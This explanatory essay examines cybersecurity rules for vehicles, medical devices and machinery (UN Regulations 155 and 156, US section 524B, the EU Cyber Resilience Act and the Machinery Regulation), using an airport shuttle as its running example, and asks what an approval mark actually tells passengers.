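The manufacturer then applies for approval of a particular type of vehicle. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, and many companies use the ISO/SAE 21434 method to do this. It must also consider every threat listed in the regulation, including forged satellite signals, dishonest staff, stolen signing keys, deleted logs and debugging ports that developers forgot to remove. The manufacturer must protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protections before approval.

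The list includes unnecessary open internet ports, fabricated software and malicious messages on a vehicle's internal network. These closely match the three stages of Miller and Valasek's attack on the Jeep Cherokee, so a manufacturer that worked through the list honestly would have had to consider all three.

The authority checks the documents and has a vehicle tested to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, can run the test alone or with the manufacturer. The test covers a sample of the measures, concentrating on the highest risks.

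This is narrower than a penetration test. An engineer could confirm that the shuttle's brakes reject commands without a valid code and never discover that all 10,000 shuttles share a key. The authority must also refuse approval if the manufacturer's own tests were not "appropriate and sufficient", but the regulation does not specify how skilled the testers must be or how long they must try.

An approved vehicle carries a mark near its data plate, with an E and a number for the country whose authority approved it (4 for the Netherlands). A passenger on the shuttle can see this mark but not the risk assessment behind the approval.

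Since other countries accept the approval, a manufacturer might look for the most lenient authority. The regulation makes this harder by requiring authorities to share their assessment methods before they first grant an approval and to upload each approval to a common database within 14 days. Authorities in other countries, but not the public, can then challenge a weak assessment.

### Monitoring and updates after the sale

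After approval, the manufacturer must keep watching for attacks and new flaws, including in vehicles already on the road. At least once a year, it must report what it found and confirm that its protections still work. The authority can demand repairs, and may withdraw the company's certificate if the response is inadequate. The manufacturer must deal with serious flaws within a "reasonable timeframe", but the regulation does not set a number of days.

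Yearly reports are useful when threats change, because they give the authority a reason to review security again. But they depend heavily on what the manufacturer notices. If an attacker led a shuttle off course with false satellite signals and its log showed a normal trip, the manufacturer might never report the incident.

A companion text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), covers software updates. As the software company itemis explains, the manufacturer needs a management system for updates as well as one for security. It must assess whether each update, including any that a mechanic installs by cable, affects the vehicle's approval. An identification number represents the approved software configuration, and the manufacturer must be able to show which software versions belong to it. For example, the testing company UL describes a number for steering software that begins with "RX79",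 after the UN regulation on steering. If an update fails, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state.

The number helps an inspector check that the shuttle at the terminal matches the approved one. But a number that the shuttle's own software reports is weaker evidence than attestation from a separate security chip.

Neither regulation certifies the airport. If control-room staff share one login, an outsider could send orders to a fully approved shuttle.

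### Five models that left the market

The clearest documented effect of Regulation 155 is that manufacturers withdrew some cars from sale in Europe. S&P Global Mobility checked press reports about nine models and confirmed that the regulation was the reason for five withdrawals: the Porsche Boxster, Cayman and Macan, and the Audi R8 and TT.

Porsche's petrol Macan dated from 2014, and the company said that compliance would cost too much and take too long because engineers would have to redevelop the car's electrical architecture (BusinessLIVE, 2024). S&P Global Mobility estimates that the work can easily cost more than $1 million even for a small, simple car, which is hard to justify for a model that is near the end of its life or sells in low numbers. Hogg (2024) suggested that the withdrawals could benefit Chinese carmakers.

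The regulation offered some flexibility for older designs. If a manufacturer could show that it had been unable to develop a type under the new management system, it could instead show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. Porsche still decided against converting the Macan, so the rule affected what a manufacturer was willing to sell.

The Macan's withdrawal from sale in the EU does not mean that it was easy to hack or that the cars still on sale are secure. Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* reported that the same model would remain available in Britain, where the rule did not yet apply. Its software was no safer there than in the EU. The withdrawal also did nothing for people who already owned a Macan.

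### Medical devices in the United States

American law takes a different approach to medical devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, printed as the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. An insulin pump with an internet connection would normally be one. Before selling it, the manufacturer must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

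- a plan to find and fix flaws after the sale, and to handle reports from outside researchers;
- the information the FDA requires to show that its procedures give "reasonable assurance" of security, and that it will provide updates;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the device.

The manufacturer must fix known unacceptable flaws on a regular schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. If someone discovers a flaw in a widely used software library, the bill of materials helps the FDA find the devices that contain it. The section does not require manufacturers to give patients that list.

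The FDA reviews applications for particular devices and does not issue a separate three-year certificate to the company. Section 524B also has no equivalent of the yearly report in Regulation 155. Medical Device Network quotes a commentator, Kozak, who expects the FDA to go beyond reviewing plans and start auditing how well manufacturers' procedures work after the sale. Such audits would address the criticism that a company can write an excellent plan and then fail to follow it.

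Older devices are the largest gap. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the requirements of section 524B do not apply to applications submitted before 29 March 2023. A pump authorised in 2022 is covered only once its manufacturer makes a change that needs a new review. Congress preserved the FDA's other powers over the safety of older devices, including their cybersecurity. Section 524B is binding, but the agency's current advice to manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), consists of recommendations.

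### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most other products with software, from baby monitors to warehouse robots. It leaves out road vehicles and medical devices that have their own EU safety rules.

Only some of its duties apply so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively using, and severe security incidents. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available for an exploited flaw, or within one month for a severe incident.

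Most of the other duties, including secure design and the repair of flaws, start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Until then, older EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment remain in place. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that products sold before that date will generally fall under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies them later. A warehouse that buys a robot in November 2027 could therefore have fewer rights to security repairs than one that buys an identical robot in January 2028.

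The duty to repair also ends with the support period. The manufacturer must base this period on how long people can be expected to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Another law firm, Matheson, notes that the manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years, which may be longer than the support period.

After support for a robot ends, the manufacturer must still warn the authorities within a day of learning that attackers have exploited a flaw in it, but the Act no longer requires the manufacturer to fix the flaw. Manufacturers also need not search their old products for problems, because the duty to report begins only when they know about one.

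### Machines that resist corruption

A warehouse robot also has to meet the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The regulation excludes motor vehicles already covered by the EU's approval law.

The regulation turns several ideas from security engineering into safety requirements. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must be able to show which safety-related software it has installed, and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. Its control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. An intruder must not be able to prevent a robot from stopping once someone has given the stop command.

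These duties begin on 20 January 2027. In January 2026, manufacturers' associations asked the European Commission to delay the cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027, to match the Cyber Resilience Act. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued that the requirements were unclear and that the relevant technical standards would not arrive until late 2026. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports the associations' estimate that compliance costs more than €1 million per basic machine design and that some manufacturers face an extra €5 million.

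The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay. In CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, it argued that the duties were already clear and that inspection bodies could be accredited without the new standards. It also pointed out that the dangers of remote access to machines were not new, and doubted that companies with nothing done so far would use the extra time.

The manufacturers have a fair complaint about the standards, because a company that does not know what counts as adequate protection may spend a lot on the wrong measures. But machines can stay in use for decades, so a delay of almost eleven months would affect workers for much longer.

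The EU's consolidated text of 29 May 2026 kept the Machinery Regulation's January start date, and EUROGIP (2026), a French body concerned with workplace risks, was still giving that date on 30 July. Parliament approved a change that removes overlapping AI requirements for machinery, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* mentions no new start date for the regulation.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
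|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156, for new road vehicles in the EU | In force |
| Section 524B, for new US applications for connected medical devices | In force since 29 March 2023 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | Start on 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation: protection against corruption | Starts on 20 January 2027; industry has asked for 11 December 2027 |

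### From "certified" to "trustworthy"

How much an approval should raise a passenger's trust depends on how often the authority approves insecure vehicles. Suppose half of all shuttle designs would resist the attackers in a reasonable threat model, and the authority approves 95% of those. If it also approves 80% of the insecure designs, about 54% of approved shuttles are secure, barely more than the 50% she would assume without the certificate. If it approves only 10% of the insecure designs, the figure rises to about 90%.

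The number of refusals doesn't show these rates. Manufacturers may withdraw a weak design before applying, as Porsche did with the Macan, so even a strict authority might refuse very few applicants. A better check would be to have an independent team attack a random sample of approved vehicles and publish how many it broke into.

Critics often say that approval examines a company's procedures more than its products. Two manufacturers could follow identical procedures and build shuttles of very different quality because one has better engineers. This criticism is only partly fair to Regulation 155, which also requires evidence and tests for each type of vehicle. Regulators also have good reason to examine procedures, because passengers depend on the manufacturer to notice new attacks and release fixes.

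Procedures still have to keep up with attackers. A company certificate issued in January 2024 could be valid today, although AI models can now break into networks that earlier models could not. The regulation requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, so a good manufacturer would have tested its vehicles again, but a passenger cannot tell from the approval mark whether it did.

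Support is another weak point for long-lived machines. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer's procedures to cover a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road, which goes further than the Cyber Resilience Act's limited support period. But GlobalAutoRegs lists a UN document containing questions about what legal basis such duties have after production ends and which authority they address. A small shuttle manufacturer could also go bankrupt, and withdrawing its certificate would not produce a security patch. To protect itself, the airport could have the manufacturer deposit its source code with a third party so that another company could repair the shuttle, or agree in advance to retire the shuttle when support ends.

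Approving a vehicle also does not determine who should control it. The Yutong bus that Ruter tested was legally in service, and security procedures that block outsiders can still leave the manufacturer with remote access. The American rule on connected vehicles targets the manufacturer's access.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine can meet every requirement and still be found to endanger people. A separate article covers such machines and lets authorities order manufacturers to fix, withdraw or recall them.

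There is no good evidence yet that these laws have reduced flaws or attacks. Their documented effects are on which models companies sell, how much they spend and what they report. A count of reported flaws would be misleading because the new reporting duties could raise the number even if products became safer. To measure the laws' effect on security, researchers would need to give equally skilled teams the same time to attack comparable vehicles designed before and after the rules. They would also have to separate the effect of the law from general progress in security engineering.

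For now, a passenger who sees the approval mark can reasonably infer that the manufacturer had security procedures, considered a long list of known threats and convinced an authority that its protections were in place. She cannot tell from the mark whether experts tried and failed to hijack the shuttle, or whether the shuttle still runs the approved version of its software. If passengers respond to certificates as weakly as people in the Vehicle X experiments responded to security ratings, few will infer anything from the mark. The safety manager can learn more by asking for the test reports behind the approval, the date of the last risk assessment and a written end date for security support.
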